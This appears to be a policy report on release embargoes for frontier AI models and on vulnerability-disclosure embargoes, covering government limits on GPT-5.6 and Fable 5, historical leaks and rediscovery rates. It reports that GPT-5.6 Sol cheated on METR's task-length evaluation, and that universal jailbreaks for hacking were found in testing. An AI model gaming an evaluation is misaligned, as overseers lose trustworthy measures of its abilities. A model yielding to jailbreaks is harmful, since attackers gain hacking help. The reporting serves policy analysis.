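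A more lasting benefit may come from a scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Before June, developers and governments had not agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model should come off the market. The draft scale has four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that unlocks only what rival models already offer would score low on the first measure, so officials using the scale would have to test rival models too.

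### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it opened the limited preview on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 companies. The request for these limits followed concerns in the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the aim was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile users got the model.

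OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it also wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. It objected to this kind of government process as a long-term default, partly because the process kept the model from people who defend computer systems.

Outside testers found that Sol, the strongest version, was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, by a margin that varied between tests. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The testing company Irregular judged the two models about equal, with Sol perhaps slightly ahead. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had a way in.

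METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete by itself, but the model cheated so often that the estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, was nearly useless. METR instead relied on scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%.

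The most worrying results concerned the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block each technique, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI's search was easier because it could see more of the safeguards' inner workings than an ordinary attacker could.

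Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, 36 days before the public launch, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after the company added defences.

CAISI ran additional tests before the wide release, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, citing a source who had confirmed it the day before. Axios did not report what CAISI had found. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

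In the system card for the 13-day preview, OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, and it kept those overall ratings at launch. The preview may have improved the safeguards, but OpenAI did not separate the fixes it made during the preview from those it made earlier. Defenders probably got only a small head start, since about 20 companies had less than two weeks to use it.

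### Voluntary cooperation or a licence?

The government's treatment of the two companies shows no clear, consistent standard. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market over what Anthropic described as a narrow jailbreak. Less than four weeks later GPT-5.6 went on general release, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. There may have been good reasons for the difference. OpenAI had worked to block the specific techniques that AISI reported, and had found that its model could not complete an attack on well-defended software by itself. But the government had not published a standard that anyone could use to check the two decisions.

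*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It says the administration now controls what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the ban on Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer. After the ban, people wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 to show that the policy was industry-wide.

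The administration rejects this description. A White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary. Yet a week earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview also differ. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first.

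The critics are right about Fable 5, because Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer it to foreign nationals while the controls were in force. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because OpenAI described the preview as a response to a request. But that request had much of the force of a requirement. OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its two best models, and HSF Kramer warns companies that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary review.

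Even so, "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it was, because a licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Without these, the Center for American Progress warns, a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, which made favouritism easier to suspect.

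The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it lost Fable 5, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

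## How often do embargoes leak, and what does a leak undo?

Nobody has complete figures on how often embargoes leak, because people rarely record the ones that hold. Reporters write about an embargo that breaks, but the public sees only a routine security notice when one runs to its planned date. The most harmful leaks may never be discovered, since a recipient who sells a flaw to an attacker has a strong reason to hide the sale.

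The best partial data on leaks come from Openwall (2026), which publishes planned and actual dates for embargoes on its two private lists, linux-distros and a slightly larger list that includes other operating systems. From January to October 2026 it recorded 139 embargoes, with a median length of 6.7 days. Five of them (3.6%) ended about a day or more early, and more overran. Two of the five concerned the Linux kernel, which accounted for only 17 of the 139.

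Short embargoes among about two dozen experienced organisations therefore seem to hold most of the time, although the public record would not include secret leaks and offers little evidence about embargoes that last for months. Embargoes may also be getting harder to keep. The shortest of the 79 embargoes that Openwall recorded in 2025 lasted 15 hours, but in May 2026 two kernel embargoes each collapsed in less than four hours.

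The table compares four embargoes that ended early. The time achieved runs until the first known attack or publication.

| Embargo | Who knew early | Time planned | Time achieved | State of the fix at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008 | Software vendors and some researchers | About 30 days after the patch | 13 days | Available for 13 days |
| SharePoint flaws, 2025 | Security companies in Microsoft's programme | 14 days before the patch | 13 days | One day from release, and incomplete |
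| Dirty Frag, 2026 | 20 organisations on linux-distros | 5 days | 4 hours | Kernel fix for one flaw of two |
| Linux ptrace flaw, 2026 | 20 organisations on linux-distros | About 5 days | 3.4 hours | – |

### How an insider confirmed a guess

The Domain Name System (DNS) converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a flaw that let attackers plant false answers in DNS servers and send users to malicious sites. Software vendors released a coordinated patch on 8 July. Kaminsky wanted to keep the details secret for 30 days after that, until a talk at the Black Hat security conference, to give organisations time to install the patch. The details became public after 13 days, according to CircleID's *Day 30*.

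Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw in public, but Edge (2008) reported that they largely ignored the request. Halvar Flake published a guess, though he admitted he had done almost no work on network protocols. On 21 July Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed, posted an explanation on its blog and quickly took it down. That day natron (2008), in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, told a mailing list that a subscriber's feed reader had already saved a copy. The next day the creator of Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, expected a working exploit by the evening, according to Zetter (2008) in *Details of DNS Flaw Leaked*.

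Accounts differ on how much Matasano gave away. natron thought that Flake's guess was close but incomplete and that Matasano supplied the missing part. techpartner.news reported that Flake was right and Matasano only confirmed it. Even confirmation alone would have done damage, because attackers can do much more with a guess once they know it is correct. Matasano's Thomas Ptacek apologised to Kaminsky. Flake did not, and objected that the embargo relied on malware writers failing to find the flaw before the conference. Flake's own guess supports that objection, since Flake had little relevant experience and still came close within two weeks.

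The leak undid only part of the embargo's benefit. Organisations that installed the patch in those 13 days lost little, and eWeek's *DNS Flaw Underscores Danger of Taking Web Security for Granted* concluded from Kaminsky's figures that a significant number of companies were protected by the time of his talk on 6 August. Those that had not yet patched lost about 16 days of the embargo. Some of the secret also survived until the talk, which showed that the flaw was much more far-reaching than the leaked details had indicated.

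### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, gives selected security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can prepare defences for their customers. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) named one member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, as the source of a leak about a flaw in Windows' Remote Desktop feature, and Microsoft expelled it. The programme came under suspicion again in 2021, after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software, but the public evidence of a leak in that case is much weaker.

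The most damaging suspected leak, in 2025, involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. A researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin that May. Hackers later compromised more than 400 organisations, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration, according to Cyber Security News. Microsoft (2025) reported that one China-based group was using the flaws to install ransomware.

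Microsoft told programme members about the SharePoint flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported these dates and his view that someone in the programme had most likely used the information to build the exploits. Microsoft's own analysis found attacks as early as 7 July, according to ProPublica. The company released a patch on 8 July, but attackers bypassed it and Microsoft had to issue another.

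A leak is plausible but unproven. The timing fits Childs's explanation, since the first attacks came before the patch and the attackers cannot have learned of the flaws by studying it. But the contest had shown about seven weeks earlier that there was something to find, and a skilled group could have found it without help. Childs also noted that most of the attack traffic came from China, which could point to a leak by a Chinese member or to Chinese hackers who found the flaws themselves.

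This embargo lasted 13 of its 14 days, but it was supposed to have a patch ready before the first attack, and it missed by a day. The first patch was also weak, which prolonged the harm, and keeping the secret perfectly would not have prevented that. The programme's members had up to 13 days to prepare their products to recognise an attack, so the early notice may still have helped their customers.

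On 20 August 2025 Microsoft announced limits on what Chinese companies could get from the programme, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Members had been receiving proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that members in countries where companies must report flaws to the government, including China, now get only a general written description. In 2012 Microsoft punished one company after a leak. The 2025 change makes future leaks less useful to attackers, whoever is responsible, but also gives honest members less to test their products against.

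### Secrets in public code

Two serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public in quick succession in spring 2026. Both let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The security firm Theori found Copy Fail with the help of its own AI tools, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported that an exploit for Copy Fail came out on 29 April, and that two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws under attack.

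Nobody seems to have leaked Copy Fail, but too few people were told about it. The finders had given the kernel's security team a working exploit, but they later learned that the team does not automatically pass such details to the distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, relayed this explanation to a security mailing list. Openwall's record contains no embargo for Copy Fail, so the distributions had no preparation time on linux-distros that a leak could have shortened.

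Dirty Frag followed a week later. Hyunwoo Kim found two related flaws, reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, and sent patches to a public mailing list for Linux networking code. Kernel developers often fix flaws this way, in public but without discussing the security implications. On 7 May Kim gave the distributions the full details and an exploit, under an embargo that was to last until 12 May. An outsider published an exploit for one of the flaws on the day the embargo began.

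The outsider, SiCk, worked from public information. According to SiCk's post to the same mailing list, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), another researcher had publicly compared one of the fixes to Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, recognised the flaw behind it and wrote an exploit, without knowing about the embargo. SiCk apologised to Kim, but told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into".

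Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public code repository, but it sometimes makes an exception for the kernel when the fix does not look like a security fix. The 20 organisations on linux-distros were therefore trying to hide the importance of a change that anyone could read. That is much harder than hiding the change itself, and it may help explain why kernel embargoes broke more often than others in 2026.

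SiCk had published only one of the two flaws. After consulting the maintainers, Kim released a full account of both, with an exploit, although the second had no fix. Kim said the two flaws together made a much more reliable attack than either alone. The announcement also let administrators protect themselves by disabling the affected parts of the kernel, if they could manage without certain encrypted connections and a file system called AFS. Kim had little choice once people knew where to look, but much of what the embargo had protected became public through Kim's response to the leak.

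The distributions got almost nothing from four hours' notice. Kim's earlier report to the kernel's maintainers was more useful because it gave them a week, in which they fixed one of the flaws. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still preparing theirs. By 11 May, Microsoft was seeing a limited number of attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

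At most eight days passed between Kim's patches and SiCk's exploit, which led James to remark in another message on how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk told iTnews that they had used no AI, so Dirty Frag shows how fast a skilled person can work without it and is not evidence that AI has sped up the process. AI did contribute indirectly to the break, because Theori's tools had helped to find Copy Fail, and that flaw taught people what to look for. A language model could also check every public change to the kernel for signs of a security fix. If attackers do this routinely, hiding fixes among public changes will stop working.

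Some maintainers worry that AI tools could leak embargoed flaws. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation suggested not using language models to write patches for flaws under embargo. The developer Greg Dahlman replied that embargoes of at most 14 days are far shorter than the time it takes to train a major model, so a model is unlikely to learn the secret and repeat it to someone else before the embargo ends. This is a good answer to the worry about training, but it does not cover the risk that someone at the AI company, or someone who breaks into its systems, could read the conversation.

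For some projects, secrecy also slows repair. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop environment for Linux, found that people other than its regular maintainers sometimes try to fix a flaw once it has a public identification number. The project cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. Under the old deadline, a leak on day 31 might have led to an earlier fix. GNOME still rejected immediate disclosure because it would pressure maintainers to fix everything urgently.

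### Does telling more people raise the risk?

Suppose that each of *n* recipients has the same chance *p* of leaking a secret, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of a leak is about 11% with 12 recipients, 39% with 50, and 87% with 200.

Openwall's record gives a rough idea of how realistic 1% is. If members of a 20-organisation list had caused all five early endings in 2026, each member's chance of leaking a given flaw would have been about 0.18%. At that rate, 50 recipients would give a 9% chance of a leak and 200 would give 31%. The rate of visible leaks by members must be lower, because an outsider ended the Dirty Frag embargo, but secret leaks could make the true rate higher. Openwall's members are also unusually disciplined. They may share a flaw only with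 colleagues who need it to prepare the fix, and a member that leaks must urgently report the leak and investigate how it happened. A company without these practices could easily be several times as likely to leak.

The record cannot show whether the risk rises with the size of the group, because nearly all of these embargoes had much the same recipients. The individual cases support the idea only in part. Kaminsky's decision to brief more researchers made Matasano's mistake possible, and Microsoft would have avoided the 2012 leak by leaving out one company. But SiCk was not on linux-distros, so the number of organisations on that list made no difference in that case. A large group can also keep a secret for months, as the companies that knew about the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre did.

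The formula assumes that recipients leak independently and are equally likely to leak. But recipients may share a contractor or answer to the same government, so several could leak together. For the same *p*, this makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives. Recipients also differ in how careful they are. Adding one with a 10% chance of leaking raises the risk about as much as adding ten with a 1% chance each, so choosing recipients well can matter more than limiting their number.

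Longer embargoes are also more likely to leak. If a recipient is equally likely to leak on any given day, doubling the length of an embargo raises the risk as much as doubling the number of recipients. Openwall limits both, with a small membership and a 14-day maximum. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 organisations and kept it from the public for another 63 days, so it took a much larger risk on both counts.

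### What leaked from Mythos

Word of Mythos got out before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Leaked news like this does little harm to testing because the evaluators' measurements stay accurate, although publicity could tempt a developer to cut the tests short. Defenders could lose part of their head start if the news reveals what kinds of flaws the model finds, much as Copy Fail showed people what to look for in the kernel. News can also make rivals hurry to match the model, which makes it harder to keep the capability from attackers. Anthropic accepted most of these risks when it described the model publicly.

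Access to Mythos Preview leaked on the day of its announcement. A small group began using the model without permission, apparently after guessing its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. The group belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models. One member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026).

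The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, two weeks later. It had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that it had access. The evidence that it did no harm is weaker, because the claim that it had not used the model for cybersecurity came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had seen no sign that the activity went further.

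The incident is useful evidence about how to count a model's recipients. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the weak point was a supplier. For a model, *n* therefore has to include every organisation whose staff or systems could provide a way in, and that number can be much larger than the list of partners. Fortune took the incident as a sign that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. That may be true, but the incident is poor evidence for it, because the group involved reportedly did no hacking.

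Unauthorised access mainly harms the effort to keep a capability from attackers. For this group, the delay achieved nothing from the first day. Even after the developer closes the account, intruders can keep using any flaws they found with the model. Defenders also lose some of their head start, though they keep any repairs already made. The intrusion did not affect the evaluators' results. The harm is smaller when a rival has already released an equally capable model, because a stolen login then gives an attacker little new.

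If a model's weights leaked, developers could never again keep its capability from attackers, who could also strip out the safeguards. Defenders' lead would shrink to the time attackers needed to find enough computing power. Evaluators' measurements of what the model can do would become more useful, because defenders would urgently need to know what they faced, but evaluators' tests of its safeguards would lose most of their value. Microsoft's decision to send some members descriptions instead of attack code suggests a sensible precaution, which is to withhold the weights from partners that don't need them. Most partners only need to send requests to a model running on the developer's computers, and a partner that never holds the weights cannot leak them.

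## How often do separate teams find the same flaw?

An embargo can fail even when everyone involved keeps the secret, because someone else may find the same flaw. The Dirty Frag embargo collapsed this way within hours in 2026. The main evidence on how often this happens comes from two 2017 studies. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), written for the research organisation RAND, found that about 5.7% of a private collection of attack code became public in a typical year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the reported serious flaws it examined in widely used programs had at least two separate finders. The higher figure is a better guide to embargoes, and most of the risk comes early.

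### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. According to Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), a German graduate student volunteering on the project made a mistake in the code in 2011, and a British consultant approved the change. The mistake let outsiders read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include the private keys that protect its traffic. Thousands of large companies relied on the code, but nobody reported the flaw for more than two years.

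Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the Heartbleed flaw around 21 March 2014 and reported it to the OpenSSL project on 1 April. Two days later the Finnish company Codenomicon also found it, while adding features to its testing tools. Codenomicon told NCSC-FI, Finland's national cybersecurity centre, about five hours after that. According to a security mailing list post by Jussi Eronen of NCSC-FI (Eronen (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*), the centre took a few hours to reproduce the flaw and a couple of days to write a technical report and prepare to notify others.

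Two groups were now planning to disclose the same flaw. OpenSSL intended to publish on 9 April. Codenomicon registered heartbleed.com on 5 April, according to the domain record that Solar Designer (2014) posted in the same thread. Early on 7 April the Linux company Red Hat emailed the private list for distributions, giving no details but offering to share them on request. About nine hours later NCSC-FI reported Codenomicon's discovery to OpenSSL. Within two hours OpenSSL published its advisory, two days early, and heartbleed.com went live that evening.

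Seifried (2014), a Red Hat security engineer writing in that thread, suspected that the second report had forced the decision, but acknowledged that there might have been other reasons. Seifried reasoned that if two groups could each find and reproduce the flaw, attackers probably could too, so it was better to warn everyone. The flaw had stayed secret for six days after Google reported it, whereas Google's policy generally gave vendors 60 days to fix a critical flaw.

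By then some companies had known about the flaw for days. Google had patched its own systems, and the internet company CloudFlare said it had heard the week before. According to eWeek, CloudFlare's chief executive said researchers involved in the discovery had passed on the warning. These were probably not the Finnish researchers, since Eronen wrote that Codenomicon told only NCSC-FI and that NCSC-FI told only OpenSSL. Facebook and Akamai also heard early, according to Illawarra Mercury's *google selfish over heartbleed security bug disclosure*, but Amazon Web Services, Yahoo and Cisco did not.

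Red Hat's email reached SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and AltLinux a few hours before Heartbleed was made public, according to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary of the Sydney Morning Herald's timeline. The warning was of little use without the details. The Debian developer Yves-Alexis Perez admitted on the mailing list that Debian had not replied in time, and thought that SUSE had asked for details and got no answer. Perez thought even the planned two days were uncomfortably short, though probably manageable.

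Others may also have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. The Illawarra Mercury cited information from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggesting that someone might have exploited it in November 2013. The newspaper also cited a Bloomberg report that the US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied. Three years after the disclosure, Ablon and Bogart knew of no confirmed attack that came before it, although many people suspected there had been some.

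### Why separate teams look in the same place

Schneier called the timing of the two Heartbleed discoveries "an odd coincidence", and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either team tipped off the other. But independent searchers often have a lot in common. Many use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. A fuzzer that anyone can download may lead two strangers to the same crash, and one of them may be a criminal. Herr and colleagues reasonably count this as rediscovery, because an embargo is equally at risk when both finders used the same tool.

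How often teams find the same flaw also depends on which kinds of flaw are in fashion. Researchers rushed to look for flaws in how computers handle fonts after learning that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had used one. According to Ablon and Bogart, the researchers essentially wiped out that class of flaws. Popular products and large rewards also attract more searchers.

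Experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they could find a flaw after hearing only that one existed in a particular piece of code. One compared the response to children's football, in which one player runs towards the ball and everyone else follows. In 2026, a public discussion of the fix for Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, led SiCk to part of Dirty Frag. Several teams also found the processor flaw Meltdown.

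Even so, many searchers can still miss a lot of flaws. Twenty-four of the exploits in RAND's collection relied on flaws very close to others that had become public, so researchers had good reason to examine that code. Nine of the 24 were still not public when the data ended in March 2016, although a code rewrite had blocked one of them in newer versions.

### What the two studies counted

RAND's data came from a single research group, which the study calls BUSBY, and covered 207 exploits (pieces of code that attack a flaw) gathered between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. To estimate a yearly rate, they imagined an owner who removed the exploits for public flaws from the collection every 365 days. The owner would have removed 5.76% of the collection in the median year, but the rate varied widely between years, with a standard deviation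 of 6.79 percentage points. With removals every 90 days, the median was 0.87% per 90-day period. If the owner had removed nothing, about 40% of the collection would have become public over the whole 14 years.

The 5.76% figure covers a stock that includes many old flaws which had already survived for years. Newly discovered flaws became public at a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 exploits from the date of discovery, and outsiders made 26 of them public within the first year, a loss of about 21% after adjusting for exploits with less than a year of data. Of those that survived, about 10% became public in the second year and another 10% in the third.

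An embargo usually protects a newly found flaw, so 21% is more relevant than the headline figure. It is probably somewhat too high, though, because the sample of 127 excludes exploits for abandoned products and those that stopped working when someone rewrote the code. Some exploits also depend on several flaws, and an outsider who finds any one of them can ruin the exploit.

Herr and colleagues gathered 2,679 flaws from bug reports, nearly all rated high or critical, and counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that is only two flaws out of 57.

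These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The July version gave higher ones, with a yearly rate that reached 19.6% in 2016. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records were reports that Google's automated testing system had filed twice, or that one person had submitted repeatedly. After the team checked the records by hand and removed these, the highest yearly rate fell to 16.3%.

Part of the remaining difference between the studies comes from who was looking. BUSBY wanted flaws that would be useful in an attack, and outsiders looking for bugs to report may have looked in different places or used different methods. In Herr and colleagues' data, which comes from bug reports, both finders were willing to report what they found and often hoped for a reward from the same company. This data is the better comparison because embargoed flaws also come mostly from people who are willing to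 report them.

Neither study could detect cases in which a second finder kept the flaw secret, a serious gap because criminals and intelligence agencies rarely report the flaws they find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles are most worried about how often an adversary finds the same flaw.

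Incomplete records hide other rediscoveries. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta with Heartbleed, so Herr and colleagues' data leave out the best-known rediscovery. Less serious flaws may also attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told the researchers that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe grade and 28.1% for the next. Both points support Herr and colleagues' view that their own rates are probably too low.

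Ablon and Bogart's study for RAND put an exploit's average life at 6.9 years. One exploit seller thought that too optimistic and told Motherboard that about one year was more typical (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). The two figures may measure different things. Exploit developers told RAND that most of their exploits stop working because the vendor changes the code, and that rediscovery is less common.

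### From a yearly rate to the risk for an embargo

If the chance of rediscovery in a year is *p* and the risk is the same every day, the chance within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/365). At 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery is about 1.4% during a 90-day embargo and about 0.2% during a 14-day one. Heartbleed was rediscovered after 13 days, and the formula gives about a 0.2% chance of that happening so soon. One such coincidence proves little, since people remember the striking cases, but larger datasets also show that this method gives wrong estimates.

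| Data | Found again within a year | Expected within 90 days at a constant rate | Recorded at about 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, whole stock | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| RAND, newly found exploits | 21% | 5.6% | – |
| Chrome | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

The Android figure is more than three times what Android's own yearly total would predict at a constant rate, and about 14 times the 1.4% derived from RAND's headline number. If other people had kept finding Android flaws as fast as they did in the first three months, they would have found about 60% of them within a year, rather than the 21.9% they did find.

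One explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose 21.9% of Android flaws are easy and nobody else finds the rest within a year. Suppose also that every 24 days someone else finds half of the easy flaws that still have only one finder. This model matches the three-month figure and predicts about 13% after one month, close to the recorded 13.9%. Most of the easy flaws have a second finder by day 90, and the yearly total stays low because nobody else finds the hard ones.

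Patching could also explain this pattern in the records. Once a patch is public, researchers gain little by reporting the flaw again, so duplicate reports stop. If vendors patch most flaws within a few months, duplicate reports will then fall even if the risk of rediscovery has stayed the same. In that case, the true yearly rate for an unpatched flaw is much higher than 21.9%. On either explanation, 5.9% is far too low a rediscovery rate for an Android flaw under a 90-day embargo.

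This limitation makes the data more useful for judging embargoes, because Herr and colleagues counted duplicates between the first report and the public patch, which is roughly the period an embargo covers. Their overall rate therefore needs no conversion. For about one serious flaw in eight, someone else reported the same flaw before the vendor released a patch. This count excludes people who found the flaw but didn't report it.

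The early risk also limits how many collisions a shorter embargo can prevent. In Chrome's records, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month and 9.5% within three months, so cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would have avoided only about a quarter of the collisions. If the rate of rediscovery were constant, the cut would avoid about two-thirds. The Android records are less suitable for this comparison because they are grouped by calendar month. A vendor worried about rediscovery gains most by fixing the flaw in the first few weeks.

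A flaw that has been reported twice is also more likely than other flaws to be reported again. About 20% of the Chrome flaws that had one duplicate report had more, whereas only 10.8% of all Chrome flaws had any. For Firefox and Android, around 30% of the flaws with one duplicate had more. This supports OpenSSL's decision to publish early, if Seifried was right about the reason. Two discoveries of Heartbleed made it more likely that others had found it or soon would, though they did not prove that attackers knew about it.

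### What AI tools change

Both studies predate AI systems that can find serious flaws by themselves. The strongest sign that duplicates have become more common since then comes from the Linux kernel, whose maintainers now handle fixes for AI-found flaws in public because different people kept reporting the same flaw on the same day. Anthropic also expects more duplicates, so it is cutting its disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30.

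GNOME shortened its deadline to get outside help with fixes, so its cut is not evidence of more duplicates. Bugcrowd's figures show that duplicates were also common before AI. The maintainers' experience is good evidence that flaws found with AI are often found by others too, but it does not give a rate to compare with 12.7%.

There are good reasons to expect a higher rate of rediscovery. A language model is a shared tool, like a fuzzer, but it can examine many more kinds of code. Two people who give the same model the same program and similar instructions are likely to find some of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues would have excluded the many reports in which Anthropic repeated its own earlier findings, because the same party made both the original and the repeat. If two strangers had used the model to find the same flaw, it would have counted as a rediscovery, and either of them could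 have been an attacker.

AI can also make hard-to-find flaws easy to find. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 27 years, so its chance of being found in any given month must have been tiny. Once several groups have models that can find it, those 27 years are a poor guide to how long it would stay secret. If AI doubled the share of flaws that are easy to find, the simple model above would give twice the risk for an embargo of any length.

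Faster searching instead makes an embargo of any given length riskier. If half of the remaining easy flaws got a second finder in eight days rather than 24, a 30-day embargo would carry the same risk that a 90-day one did before. A cut like Anthropic's would then only keep the risk the same. When duplicates arrive on the same day, as the kernel's maintainers describe, even a very short embargo will often be too long.

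### Could there be too many flaws for collisions to matter?

Some people expect collisions to stay rare because software contains so many flaws. Ablon and Bogart attribute this view to Schneier, who argued in 2014 that flaws are plentiful. They contrast it with the view of the security analyst Dan Geer, who thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them. The low yearly collision rate that Ablon and Bogart found could mean that flaws are very numerous, very hard to find, or both.

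If a program has far more flaws than either of two teams finds, and all the flaws are equally easy to find, the teams will find few of the same ones. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that it found with Mythos Preview. If Firefox had contained 5,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and another team had also found 271, the two lists would have had only about 15 flaws in common, or about 5% of each list. RAND's data also show that many flaws stay hidden for a long time. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of exploits last more than nine and a half years.

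Some flaws are easier to find than others, and people do not search at random, so two teams can find the same flaw even when thousands of others remain undiscovered. In the 17 months that Herr and colleagues studied, Android had 352 serious flaws, and more than a fifth of them were each reported independently by more than one finder.

AI weakens the argument further, because a team with enough computing power can search a whole program instead of sampling parts of it. Two teams that do this with equally good models may each find most of the flaws such models can find, so their lists would be similar even if many harder flaws remained. A large supply of flaws still makes it less likely that a second team will find one that took unusual skill or a great deal of computing to discover. But if only one developer's model can find that flaw, it may stay secret only until a rival's model is as capable.

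## How long does one AI developer stay ahead, and what does parity take from a window?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic usually matched each other within weeks. Google was sometimes months behind, and the best open-weight models were about two to seven months behind. A 30-day testing window will therefore usually close before an open-weight model catches up, but a rival company may well release an equally capable model during the window. If that happens, testers can still learn nearly as much about the first model, but defenders lose part of their head start, and the attempt to keep the capability from attackers may fail completely.

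### How far behind are open-weight models?

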